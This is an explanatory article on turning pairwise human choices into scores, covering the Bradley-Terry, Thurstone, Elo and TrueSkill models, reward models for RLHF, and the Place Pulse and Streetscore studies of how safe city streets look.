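# Learning scores from pairwise human comparisons, from chatbot replies to images and streets

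## How choices between two items become scores

Pairwise comparison measures a quality by having people compare two items and choose one. It suits qualities that no instrument can measure, such as how well a pupil writes, how roast pork tastes, how helpful a chatbot's reply is, or how safe a street looks. People say which of two streets looks safer, rather than rating each out of 10, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each street. The scores are scaled so that the difference between two of them predicts how often people will choose one street over the other. The models date from the 1920s, when their inventors wanted to score handwriting samples and chess players. Research groups were collecting choices between street photographs by 2013, some years before anyone built the large collections of choices between chatbot replies that developers use to train AI language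 models.

Researchers usually ask people to compare items because people compare more consistently than they rate. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) make this case for school essays in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, since standards vary between examiners and even a single examiner can be inconsistent. The statistician Ralph Bradley, who came to the subject from food tasting, added in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that tasters tire less when they judge only a few samples at once. However, each comparison carries less information than a rating, and a hundred photographs make 4,950 possible pairs. A choice within a pair shows which item someone prefers but not how strongly, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*.

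### What one comparison records

The record of a comparison has four essential parts: the context, item A, item B, and the choice. The context is whatever the chooser judges the two items against. The two records below are invented, but real ones look much the same.

| Part of the record | Two chatbot replies | Two street photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A user's prompt asking how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt | The question "Which place looks safer?" |
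| Item A | A reply recommending cold water and salt | A photograph of a terraced street with parked cars |
| Item B | A reply recommending hot water and an iron | A photograph of an underpass beside a shuttered shop |
| Choice | A | A |
| Sometimes recorded as well | Who chose; "much better" or "slightly better" | Who chose, and where they live; "equal" |

Researchers studying streets can ask thousands of people the same question about thousands of photographs, so people can compare any photograph with any other. With chatbots, the prompt changes from one record to the next, and people compare a reply only with other replies to the same prompt. This difference strongly affects the kind of score each field can use.

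Kaufmann and colleagues infer strength of preference from response times rather than ratings, reasoning that a quick choice often means a strong preference. Because some people are faster than others, they rank each annotator's response times separately.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The most common way to get from such records to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two items. The model sets the chance that people choose A over B at

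P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function σ converts any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that people choose A divided by the chance that they choose B. Statisticians often write the same model with positive strengths, π = e^s. The chance of choosing A is then A's share of the combined strength, π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

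Suppose people chose A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B over C in 7 of 10. The odds are 4 for the first pair and 2.333 for the second, so the score gaps are ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 2.333 = 0.847. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is 2.23. Although nobody has compared A with C, the scores imply that people would choose A over C with probability σ(2.23), or about 90%.

The prediction assumes that odds multiply along a chain. Here 4 × 2.333 = 9.333, and odds of 9.333 to 1 are a 90% chance. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this rule to I. J. Good, who showed in 1955 that anyone who accepts it must also accept the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule is a strong assumption. Circular choices, as in rock, paper, scissors, violate it, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that no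 set of scores can reproduce them. The example also has little data, so a 95% interval for A's chance against C, by the usual large-sample approximation, runs from about 54% to 99%.

Several people arrived at this model, or close to it, separately, beginning with the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* started from the fact that the same observer, shown the same two handwriting samples twice, may choose differently. He supposed that the impression a sample makes varies from one look to the next, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression then. The distance between two typical values is the distance between the samples on the scale. In the simplest version, his Case V, impressions of every item vary by the same amount. The chance of choosing A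 is then Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit is the spread of a single impression. Thurstone thought it reasonable to pool many people's choices unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices".

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players. His paper, which appeared in English in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, begins with tournaments in which everyone plays everyone else equally often, so counting wins is enough to rank the players. Zermelo introduced the ratio of strengths given above for the harder case, in which some pairs have met more often than others. *Introductory note to 1928*, by Glickman, describes how Zermelo applied it to the New York tournament of 1924 and how the subject was then mostly neglected for about 25 years. (Many authors date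 Zermelo's paper to 1929.) Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce based the model on a theory of choice. His axiom states that the relative chance of choosing one option over another stays the same whatever other options are available. It follows that, among any number of options, the probability of choosing one is its strength divided by the total strength of them all. In a well-known objection, a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The axiom implies that the traveller will now choose each of the three a third of the time, but they would presumably still take the car half the time.

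Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's differ only in the curve that turns a score difference into a probability. If impressions follow a particular skewed distribution, the Gumbel, instead of the normal, Thurstone's model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in applications. In the example, A's chance of beating C is 91% under Thurstone's Case V and 90% under Bradley-Terry. The curves differ more at the extremes. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone's.

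### Fitting the scores

Three items in a chain need only two logarithms. With hundreds of items and a tangle of comparisons, no scores will match every observed proportion, and the analyst needs a rule for choosing a compromise. The standard rule is maximum likelihood: take the scores under which the choices that people made were most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Let w(i, j) be the number of times people chose item i over item j. The log-likelihood is

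L = Σ w(i, j) × log σ(s(i) − s(j)),

with the sum running over every ordered pair of items. In the example it has four terms, with weights 8, 2, 7 and 3, and it reaches its maximum at the gaps of 1.386 and 0.847 found above.

People who train neural networks prefer to minimise something, and they usually work through the record in small batches. They therefore flip the sign and treat each comparison as a term of its own. When someone chose item c and rejected item r, the term is

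loss = −log σ(s(c) − s(r)).

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert derives the same expression for replies to a prompt. The loss is close to zero when the chosen item has a much higher score than the other, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the chosen item has the lower score.

Training reduces the loss by moving both scores a small step down the slope of the loss. If d is the gap s(c) − s(r), the slope is −(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the chosen item's score and 1 − σ(d) with respect to the rejected item's score. Since 1 − σ(d) is the model's probability for the opposite choice, a surprising choice moves the scores further than an expected one. For example, suppose two scores differ by 0.5 and people chose the higher-scored item. The model's probability for that choice was 0.622, so the loss is 0.474 and the slope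 has size 0.378. With a step size of 0.1, the chosen item's score rises by 0.038 and the rejected item's falls by 0.038. The gap widens to 0.576, the probability of the observed choice rises to 0.640, and the loss drops to 0.446. If people had chosen the lower-scored item, the loss would have been 0.974 and each score would have moved by 0.062, narrowing the gap to 0.376.

Adding up these slopes over a whole record gives the slope of the log-likelihood for each item, which is the number of times people chose the item minus the number of times the model predicts they would. The best scores maximize the log-likelihood, so they make these two numbers equal for every item. Bradley illustrates this with a taste test of four variants of a product, in which nobody compared the third variant with the fourth.

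| Variant | Comparisons | Times chosen | Share chosen | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 26% | 0.108 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 79% | 0.519 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 48% | 0.229 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 39% | 0.143 |

Variant 1 has the lowest strength. Tasters chose it more often than variant 3 only because it appeared in more than twice as many comparisons. Tasters never compared variants 3 and 4, but the fitted strengths imply that 62% would choose variant 3. The model fits the pairs they did compare well. For example, it predicts 116 choices of variant 2 over variant 1, and the actual number was 112. Bradley's formal test also gave no reason to doubt the model. In his experience with food testing, the model usually fits. When it didn't, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

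*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes a short procedure, already in Zermelo's paper, for finding the strengths. It starts with any strengths. For each item, it divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two strengths, then adds up the results. The item's new strength is its number of wins divided by that total. The procedure then rescales the strengths to sum to 1 and repeats until they stop changing. In the taste test, with every strength starting at 0.25, variant 1 gets 66 / (251 / 0.5) = 0.131, which rescaling raises to 0.137. After about ten rounds it settles at 0.108. The first round ranks the items by their share of wins, and later rounds also account for which opponents each item faced. The Q-score, which street-image researchers used in 2013, makes a simpler correction for opponents.

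The basic model does not allow ties, and Thurstone's method did not accept "equal" as an answer. Zermelo suggested in a footnote counting every decisive game twice and a draw as one win and one loss. Glickman warns that this makes the scores look more precise than they are, because it doubles the apparent amount of data. Other models, which Hunter also covers, give ties a probability of their own. In one of them, judges estimate the score difference with some error and declare a tie when the estimated difference is smaller than a threshold. The threshold is estimated from the data along with the scores.

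### What choices cannot determine

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. This means the zero point can't be determined from the data, and whoever fits the model has to choose it, for instance by making all the scores add up to zero. You can't tell from a score of 2.23 alone whether an item is good, because it could be the best item in a bad set.

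The same reasoning applies to parts of a dataset. Comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and each comparison is a line joining two points. If people compared Boston photographs only with each other, and Vienna photographs only with each other, adding 5 to just the Vienna scores would also change no prediction, so the data could not show which city looks safer. The graph must be connected, with a path of comparisons from every item to every other. One pair linking the two cities is enough in principle, but any conclusion about which city looks safer would then depend on how people judged that pair. Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that estimates from sparse or poorly connected graphs can be unstable. They cite a finding from 101 sets of educational comparisons that roughly ten comparisons per item are generally enough for reliable scores.

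Even a connected graph can fail to give finite scores. Suppose D was compared only with E, and people chose D all 10 times. The probability of that result is 0.62 if D's score is 3 higher than E's, 0.94 if it is 5 higher, and 0.9995 if it is 10 higher. A larger gap always fits better, so no gap is best, and a program that maximises the likelihood will keep raising D's score until something stops it. The same happens when every item in one group beats every item it meets from another. Hunter gives the exact condition for finite scores, which Lester Ford proved in 1957: however you divide the items into two groups, people must have chosen at least one item from each group over an item from the other.

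Small samples can easily violate this condition. An item with an even chance of winning each of three independent comparisons will win all three or lose all three a quarter of the time. Analysts commonly address this by penalizing extreme scores or, in Bayesian terms, by using a prior distribution that makes moderate scores more likely before any data come in. Either method gives every item a finite score, even in a disconnected graph, but an unbeaten item's score depends heavily on the penalty chosen.

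### Updating scores one result at a time

Every score so far has been a per-item score, a separate number for each item estimated from that item's comparisons. An analyst can fit these numbers all at once, as Bradley did, or adjust them after each result, as in chess ratings. In Arpad Elo's 1959 system, the winner of a game gains a constant, the K-factor, multiplied by one minus the winner's expected chance of winning, and the loser loses the same number of points. With a K-factor of 24, a favourite with a 62% chance gains about 9 points for winning, and an underdog with a 38% chance gains about 15. This is the gradient step described above, with the K-factor in place of the step size. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel note in *TrueSkill* that Elo's system with a normal curve is Thurstone's Case V, and that the logistic curve in most current versions makes it a Bradley-Terry model.

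An Elo rating gradually gives old games less weight, which suits players who improve or decline. For a fixed set of photographs this is a drawback, because the final scores depend on the order of the comparisons. The rating also does not include a measure of how much evidence it is based on.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service, keeps an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A newcomer starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.3. Each result changes a player's estimate a lot when the uncertainty is high and only a little when it is low. Because the starting values act as a prior, even an unbeaten newcomer gets a finite estimate. A draw counts as evidence that the two players' performances were within a set margin of each other. The service displayed the estimate minus three times the uncertainty,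 so players started at zero and needed a solid record to reach the top of the table.

TrueSkill put the two players in the wrong order in 32.4% of one-on-one matches from the Halo 2 beta test, and Elo did so in 33.2%. Elo was slightly better in matches between small teams. TrueSkill had a clearer advantage in speed. Its estimates for two highly rated players settled after about ten games each, while their Elo ratings were still climbing.

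### From scores to scoring functions

Fitting a separate score to each item works only for items that people have compared. A city with a million street views would need millions of choices, and a chatbot writes new replies all the time. The alternative is a scoring function, a model trained to compute a score from an item's content, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a reply. The loss stays the same, but all items now share the model's parameters instead of each having its own free number. Each gradient step changes those parameters so that the chosen item's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

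Lambert describes how developers usually build a scoring model for text. They take a language model already trained to predict text and add a small final layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last word of the reply and outputs a single number. The input includes both the prompt and the reply, so the number scores the reply as a response to that prompt. Lambert adds that developers commonly go through the comparisons only once in training, because further passes make the model fit the particular examples too closely.

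Chatbot data practically require a scoring function. Since people compare replies only within a prompt, the comparison graph splits into thousands of tiny, disconnected groups, often of two replies each. When a group has two replies and one comparison, the chosen reply is always unbeaten. Fitting a separate score for each reply would therefore be worthless. A scoring function assumes that replies with similar content deserve similar scores, so comparisons on one prompt can inform scores on another. Some indeterminacy remains, because one could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss on any comparison. The choices themselves therefore do not establish that a reply scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a reply scoring 2 on another.

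Both approaches are possible with street photographs, and also with language models, depending on what counts as an item. Fang and colleagues point out that public chatbot rankings treat each chatbot as an item and each comparison of two replies as a match between the chatbots that wrote them. Per-item scores work well in these rankings because there are few chatbots and many matches.

### Scores as rewards

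Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a scoring function to train another model. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so RLHF uses human choices instead. The system produces pairs of outputs, people choose between them, and a scoring function, called a reward model, learns from the choices. The system then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built on earlier attempts of this kind and were the first to make the method work at the scale of modern neural networks.

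Their items were video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A person could choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. A tie counted as half a choice for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs that people declined to compare. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for its individual moments, and the researchers fitted those rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss. Choices don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so the researchers shifted the rewards to average zero before using them. People also sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of responses were random, which keeps a single slip on an easy pair from distorting the scores.

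With 700 human choices per task, the method did nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Its results on Atari games, with 5,500 choices per game, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no true reward to compare against, using 900 choices they made themselves in under an hour.

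Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because, in their experience, people gave them more consistently than numerical scores, though they report no measurements of this. They also used a simulated judge with perfect knowledge of the true reward to test whether a system learns better from comparisons or from the judge's exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

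One of their experiments exposed a weakness of learned rewards. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the scoring function learned only from a beginner's clumsy play and captured only part of what the game rewards. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting new comparisons of the system's current play throughout training prevented this.

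## Place Pulse 1.0: scoring street images from their own votes

Street photographs are the simplest case, because a single question applies to every pair and each photograph can collect enough votes for its own score. Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013), in *The Collaborative Image of The City*, used such scores to measure how unequal cities look. They collected the votes through a website called Place Pulse, and their dataset is now known as Place Pulse 1.0. Earlier surveys had asked people to rate images, usually from 1 to 10, but were too small to map whole cities.

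The website showed each visitor two images at random and asked a single question about them: which place looked safer, which looked more upper-class, or which looked more unique. The visitor clicked on an image or called the two equal. The site did not reveal where the images came from, so a neighbourhood's reputation could sway only those who recognised the place. There were 4,136 images: 1,706 of New York, 1,236 of Boston, 650 of Linz and 544 of Salzburg. In all, 7,872 people from 91 countries cast 208,738 votes. (The paper's counts for the three questions add up to slightly more, 211,888.)

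A photograph has no sound or smell, and its appeal can depend on the weather. Each image also covers only a 90-degree view, so the researchers often included two images of the same spot facing different directions, each with its own score.

### The Q-score

For each question, every image has a number of wins, losses and ties. Its win rate is its wins divided by all its comparisons, ties included, and its loss rate is its losses divided by the same total. Salesses and colleagues combined these rates into a Q-score:

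Q = 10/3 × (win rate + mean win rate of the images it beat − mean loss rate of the images that beat it + 1)

The two means correct for which images an image happened to be compared with. An image's score rises more when the images it beats usually win, and falls more when the images that beat it usually lose. Each of the three rates lies between 0 and 1, so the sum in brackets lies between 0 and 3, and multiplying by 10/3 converts it to a scale from 0 to 10.

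The earlier three-item example shows how the formula works. People chose A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B over C in 7 of 10, but never compared A with C. In the table, each opponent counts once for every win or loss against it.

| Image | Win rate | Mean win rate of images it beat | Mean loss rate of images that beat it | Q-score | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5.67 | 2.23 |
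| B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 5.08 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.00 | 0 |

A's Q-score is 10/3 × (0.80 + 0.45 − 0.55 + 1) = 5.67. Both methods rank the images in the same order but space them differently. People preferred A to B more strongly than B to C, and the Bradley-Terry gap is likewise larger between A and B (1.39) than between B and C (0.85). The Q-score gap is instead smaller between A and B (0.58) than between B and C (1.08). Unlike a difference between Bradley-Terry scores, a difference between Q-scores does not correspond to a fixed probability that one image is chosen over the other.

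The Q-score corrects for opponents only once, using their raw win and loss rates, while a Bradley-Terry fit keeps adjusting every score until they are all consistent with one another. The raw rates also include the opponents' results against the image itself. If A had beaten B nine times instead of eight, A's Q-score would still be 5.67, because the extra win would make B count as a weaker opponent.

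The Q-score formula was designed for thousands of images, so three are a harsh test of it. When each image is compared with dozens of random opponents, no single opponent affects its score much, and the corrections are similar for all images. In *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception*, Gu, Quintana and colleagues (2025) calculated both Q-scores and TrueSkill scores from the same votes on street images. The two sets of scores correlated above 0.9 in every condition, so the choice between them makes little difference for ranking images or colouring a map. The Q-score also stays finite for an image that wins every comparison, whereas an unpenalised Bradley-Terry score would not.

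The score handles ties poorly, because a tie lowers an image's own win rate exactly as much as a loss does, even if the other image is excellent. The average image would score about 5 if people chose at random and never called a tie, but every image would score 3.3 if they called every pair equal (counting the empty averages as zero). Christiano and colleagues' rule avoids this by counting a tie as half a choice for each side.

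### How repeatable the scores are

To see whether other votes would have produced the same scores, Salesses and colleagues split the votes into two non-overlapping sets, calculated Q-scores from each, and squared the correlation between the two sets of scores. A result of 100% would mean perfect agreement. Neither set can contain more than half the votes, so the reliability figures below are projections, made by measuring agreement for sets up to that size and extending the curve to the full number of votes.

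| Question | Votes | Comparisons per image | Projected reliability | Transitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 93,622 | 45 | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| More upper-class | 70,157 | 34 | 84.4% | 87.0% |
| More unique | 48,109 | 23 | 56.0% | 83.3% |

Each vote compares two images, so the number of comparisons per image is twice the number of votes divided by the number of images. A reliability of 86.3% corresponds to a high correlation of 0.93. Reliability was much lower for uniqueness, which had about half as many votes as safety. People may also agree less about what looks unique.

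The researchers' rule of thumb was that each image needs 22 to 32 votes for a reliability above 75%. Gu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 309 students and 90 images of Lima, Amsterdam and Athens, aiming for a reliability of 80%. Depending on the question, Q-scores needed 22 to 29 comparisons per image and TrueSkill scores needed 29 to 37. Averaging ratings on a five-point scale required only 12 to 19 ratings per image, and the ratings took less time to give.

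Those results complicate the usual case for comparisons. Students agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating (0.59 against 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when the same students answered again ten days later, their ratings were more consistent than their comparisons (0.86 against 0.71, on a measure that counts small changes less heavily). The two formats offer different numbers of answers, so neither contrast is quite fair. Gu and colleagues still recommend comparisons for surveys that have the resources to collect them, because the number of comparisons needed varied less from question to question than the number of ratings did.

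High reliability means that more votes from the same sort of people would give nearly the same scores, even if those people disagree with each other. In Place Pulse 1.0, 76% of participants said they were men and 21% women, and their median age was 28. Salesses and colleagues calculated separate scores for men and women, for people above and below the median age, and for people inside and outside the United States. These scores matched about as well as scores from random groups of the same size. This is somewhat reassuring, although the later SPECS survey was better designed to find differences between groups.

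### What a transitivity rate shows

If people choose A over B and B over C, they ought to choose A over C, and a set of choices that respects this is called transitive. Three images make three pairs, so without ties there are eight possible results. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) point out in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* that six of the eight are transitive and two are circular. Random clicking would therefore produce transitive results 75% of the time. Salesses and colleagues describe the transitivity rates of 83% to 87% in the table as high, but 87% is about halfway between 75% and 100%.

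However, the article doesn't define the rates it reports. Another natural definition is how often A beat C when A beat B and B beat C. Coin flips would then give a lower baseline of 50%, because each circular result contains three such cases and each transitive result only one.

A rate below 100% doesn't show that people's perceptions go in circles. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance of a circular result is then

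2 × σ(1) × σ(1) × σ(−2) = 2 × 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.127,

so 87% of results would be transitive, although no circularity exists in the underlying scores. Images with closer scores would give a lower rate. Maas and colleagues recommend showing each pair to the same person several times, so that a cycle of steady preferences stands out from a cycle caused by slips. Place Pulse could not do this, because random pairing spread 93,622 safety votes over 8.6 million possible pairs and the votes in any triple usually came from different people.

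A high rate does not establish that the Bradley-Terry model fits either, because the model also requires odds to multiply along a chain. To test this, researchers must compare predicted choices with actual ones, as Bradley did in his taste test.

### From city scores to homicides

The four cities had similar average safety scores, from 4.47 in New York to 4.94 in Boston, but scores varied more within the American cities. The standard deviation was 1.41 in New York and 1.48 in Boston, against 0.80 in Linz and 0.88 in Salzburg. Similar-looking places also formed larger clusters in the American cities. Salesses and colleagues concluded that Boston and New York look more unequal than Linz and Salzburg. Some of the difference could be due to the photography, since the American images came from Google Street View, while people took the Austrian ones by hand on site.

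Safety and class scores were strongly correlated, with each accounting for 69% of the variation in the other. The researchers treated the remaining 31% as a real difference between looking safe and looking upper-class, but part of it must be noise, since even two sets of safety votes don't match perfectly.

To check that the scores were informative, the researchers compared them with homicides in New York zip codes from 2003 to 2011. Their regression predicted the logarithm of the number of homicides plus one, so that zip codes with no homicides could be included. Because neighbouring zip codes tend to be similar, the researchers split each explanatory variable into a part that follows the pattern of the surrounding area and a local remainder.

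Population, area, income and age together accounted for 69.9% of the variation in homicides. Adding each zip code's average safety and class scores, and the spread of those scores within it, raised this to 79.4%, a statistically significant improvement. Population, area and the perception scores, without income and age, accounted for 52.9%.

Zip codes that looked safer had fewer homicides. Zip codes that looked more upper-class also had fewer when the regression left out safety scores, but the relationship reversed when it included both. The researchers took this to mean that, of two areas that look equally safe, the one that looks more upper-class tends to have more homicides. This reversal is hard to interpret because the two scores are so strongly correlated.

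Salesses and colleagues say they are not claiming that appearance causes crime. But they rule out missing variables such as policing or race because the regression's errors showed no geographical pattern, and this goes too far. A missing variable that varies with the perception scores can be absorbed into their coefficients and leave no pattern in the errors. The analysis supports the narrower conclusion that votes from strangers on the internet contain information about New York neighbourhoods that income, age, population and area do not.

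### Streetscore: scores first, then a regression

Even the most ambitious surveys had covered only a handful of cities, with fewer than ten images per square mile. *Streetscore* (Naik, Philipoom and colleagues, 2014) trained a scoring function in two steps on the 2,920 images of New York and Boston, then used it to extend the safety scores to new streets.

Naik and colleagues first turned the votes into scores using TrueSkill instead of the Q-score formula, treating each image as a player and each vote as a match. They rescaled the results to 0–10 and also called them Q-scores. The estimates settled after about 16 votes per image, and the average image had 36. Settling is an easier test to pass than the one Gu and colleagues used, because an estimate can stop moving and still differ from the one a fresh set of votes would give.

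In the second step, a program described each image as a list of numbers, and a regression learned to predict the image's score from those numbers, without using the votes again. The researchers tried eleven kinds of description and kept three. The first counts small texture patterns separately for the ground, upright surfaces, foliage and sky. The second counts colours in the same four regions, and the third summarises the layout of the scene. The method, support vector regression, predicts the score as a weighted sum of these numbers. In training, it ignores errors smaller than a tolerance and penalises larger errors and large weights.

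On images held out of training, the predictions accounted for 54% of the variation in the TrueSkill scores. Using all eleven descriptions raised this only to 57%. Noise in the votes probably explains only a small part of the remaining variation, since separate sets of safety votes agreed with each other much better than the predictions agreed with the scores.

The researchers also tested whether Streetscore could sort images into "safe" and "unsafe", and its accuracy depended heavily on how many middling streets the test omitted. It was right 78% of the time when the dividing line was the average score, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out all images within one standard deviation of the average raised this to 93%. Streetsblog NYC's *What Can an Algorithm Tell Us About How People Perceive Streets* (2014) reported 84% accuracy in telling streets below 4.5 from streets above 5.5.

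Naik and colleagues used Streetscore to rate more than a million images from 27 American cities, at 200 images per square mile. The MIT Media Lab published interactive maps of the results, and CityLab's *The Value of a City's 'StreetScore'* (2016) described the project as useful to researchers and urban planners. Place Pulse also led to the lab's Streetchange, an algorithm that measures physical change in streets from Street View images.

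A model trained on New York and Boston, both in the American Northeast, may not work elsewhere. *Learning High-level Judgments of Urban Perception* (Ordonez and Berg, 2014) used the same 2,920 images to train models on one of the two cities and test them on the other, and reported good results. But the two cities are fairly close together and have much in common. Naik and colleagues had no votes for more distant cities, so they tested against income instead. Across nine cities within 200 miles of New York, average Streetscore and family income had a correlation of 0.81. They fitted a line to those nine cities and checked how well it predicted income farther away. The typical error was under $2,400 for cities up to 1,100 miles from New York and about $8,000 beyond that, with large errors in Arizona, California and Texas. They proposed 1,100 miles as a tentative limit for using the model.

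This is weak evidence about perceived safety. Income and appearance could be related differently in Phoenix even if Streetscore scored every Phoenix street as voters would. A city's average score can also be accurate even if many of its street scores are wrong. Within the original two cities, Streetscore was off by as much as 2.8 points on images with features rare in its training data, such as colourful graffiti, overpasses and modern architecture.

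It is also unclear what kind of safety the scores measure, because the question did not distinguish between traffic and crime, as Streetsblog NYC noted. Queens Boulevard, which has a high rate of traffic injuries, scored poorly, but so did industrial zones and streets under elevated highways. A map of perceived safety also cannot stand in for a map of crime. In *An interpretable machine learning framework for measuring urban perceptions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied a similar two-step method to Inner London, using later Place Pulse votes, Elo ratings and a different kind of regression. Areas that looked safer had slightly more recorded crime, with a correlation of 0.18. The researchers suggest that thieves are drawn to the crowds in prosperous central districts full of shops and tourists.

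The two-step method is convenient because anyone can inspect the scores before training and then use any regression they like. Its weakness is that the regression treats every score as equally certain. Streetscore's regression ignored TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates, so an image with few votes counted as much as one with many. This probably did little harm with 36 votes per image. Place Pulse 2.0 had far fewer votes per image, and its researchers trained a network directly on the pairs.

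## Place Pulse 2.0: training a network on sparse comparisons

Place Pulse 2.0 covered 110,988 images, up from about 4,000 in the first version, and most received only a handful of votes on each question. In *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) therefore trained a neural network on the comparisons instead of scoring each image from its own votes. This let votes on one street inform the scores of similar-looking streets.

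### Too few votes per image

The researchers laid a uniform grid of points over 56 cities in 28 countries and collected Google Street View images taken between 2007 and 2012. From May 2013 to February 2016, 81,630 people made 1,169,078 comparisons on the project's website. Each person picked one of six questions and then saw random pairs of images. The questions asked which place looked safer, livelier, more beautiful, wealthier, more depressing or more boring.

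Dubey and colleagues report an average of 3.35 comparisons per image for each question. Their table lists 7.67 for safety, 5.52 for liveliness and between 2.40 and 3.46 for the other four questions. Counting each comparison once for each of its two images gives 6.7 for safety and 3.5 on average. The researchers do not explain these differences, though the table may leave out images that never came up under a given question. All these figures are far below the 24 to 36 comparisons per image that they say TrueSkill needs for stable scores. They estimate that reaching this range would take 1.2 to 1.9 million comparisons per question, at least three times as many as the safety question received in 33 months.

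With only three comparisons each, a quarter of exactly average images would win all three or lose all three, and so look like the best or worst in the collection. With 30 comparisons, the chance of winning all or losing all is about one in 500 million.

Less extreme errors are also common. Suppose one image wins 60% of its comparisons in the long run and another wins 40%. After three comparisons each, the better image has more wins only 54% of the time. The two images tie 28% of the time, and the worse image leads 18% of the time. After 30 comparisons each, the better image leads about 93% of the time.

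The votes were also spread unevenly. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, found 1,530 images with at least 22 safety votes. There would probably be none if every image had been equally likely to appear. Gu and colleagues warn that this unevenness casts doubt on the reliability of studies that use the data. People also rarely judged the same pair twice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UrbanAlign*, counted only 4,819 pairs with two or more votes among 1,194,720, so there is little direct evidence of how often two people agree about a pair. (Counts differ between versions of the data. Salesses and Hidalgo (2020), in *Place Pulse*, describe their public release as containing more than 1.5 million reports.)

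### A pair classifier and a ranking network

Dubey and colleagues built two networks. The first, Streetscore-CNN, takes two images and predicts which one people chose:

1. Each image goes through an image encoder, a stack of layers that turns pixels into numbers describing visual patterns. The two encoders share the same weights, so a street gets the same description whether it appears on the left or the right.
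2. The network joins the two descriptions and passes them through further layers, which compare them.
3. A final layer gives one probability for the left image and one for the right. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the image that people chose.

The researchers took the encoders' starting weights from AlexNet and VGGNet, which other groups had trained to recognise objects, and from PlacesNet, which had been trained to recognise types of scene.

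The classifier's loss resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, since both take the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, that probability depends only on the difference between two scores. The classifier isn't constrained this way, so it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and can even pick a different winner when the same two images swap sides. It also doesn't produce a score for each image that could be plotted on a map.

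The second network, Ranking Streetscore-CNN, adds a branch that supplies the missing score. The branch reads each image's description separately, again with shared weights, and outputs a single number, f. If people chose image c and rejected image r, the ranking loss is

ranking loss = max(0, f(r) − f(c))².

The ranking loss is a squared hinge loss, which is zero when the chosen image has the higher score and otherwise equals the square of the gap between the scores. The network's total loss is the classification loss plus λ times the ranking loss, and the researchers picked the λ that gave the best accuracy on a small set of validation comparisons. After training, the network predicts that the image with the higher f will win.

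The next table compares this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss. The last column shows a common variant with a margin of 1, where the loss is zero only if the chosen image's score is at least 1 higher than the other's.

| Chosen image's score minus the other's | Bradley-Terry loss | Hinge loss as printed | Hinge loss with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 9 | 16 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1 | 4 |
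| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
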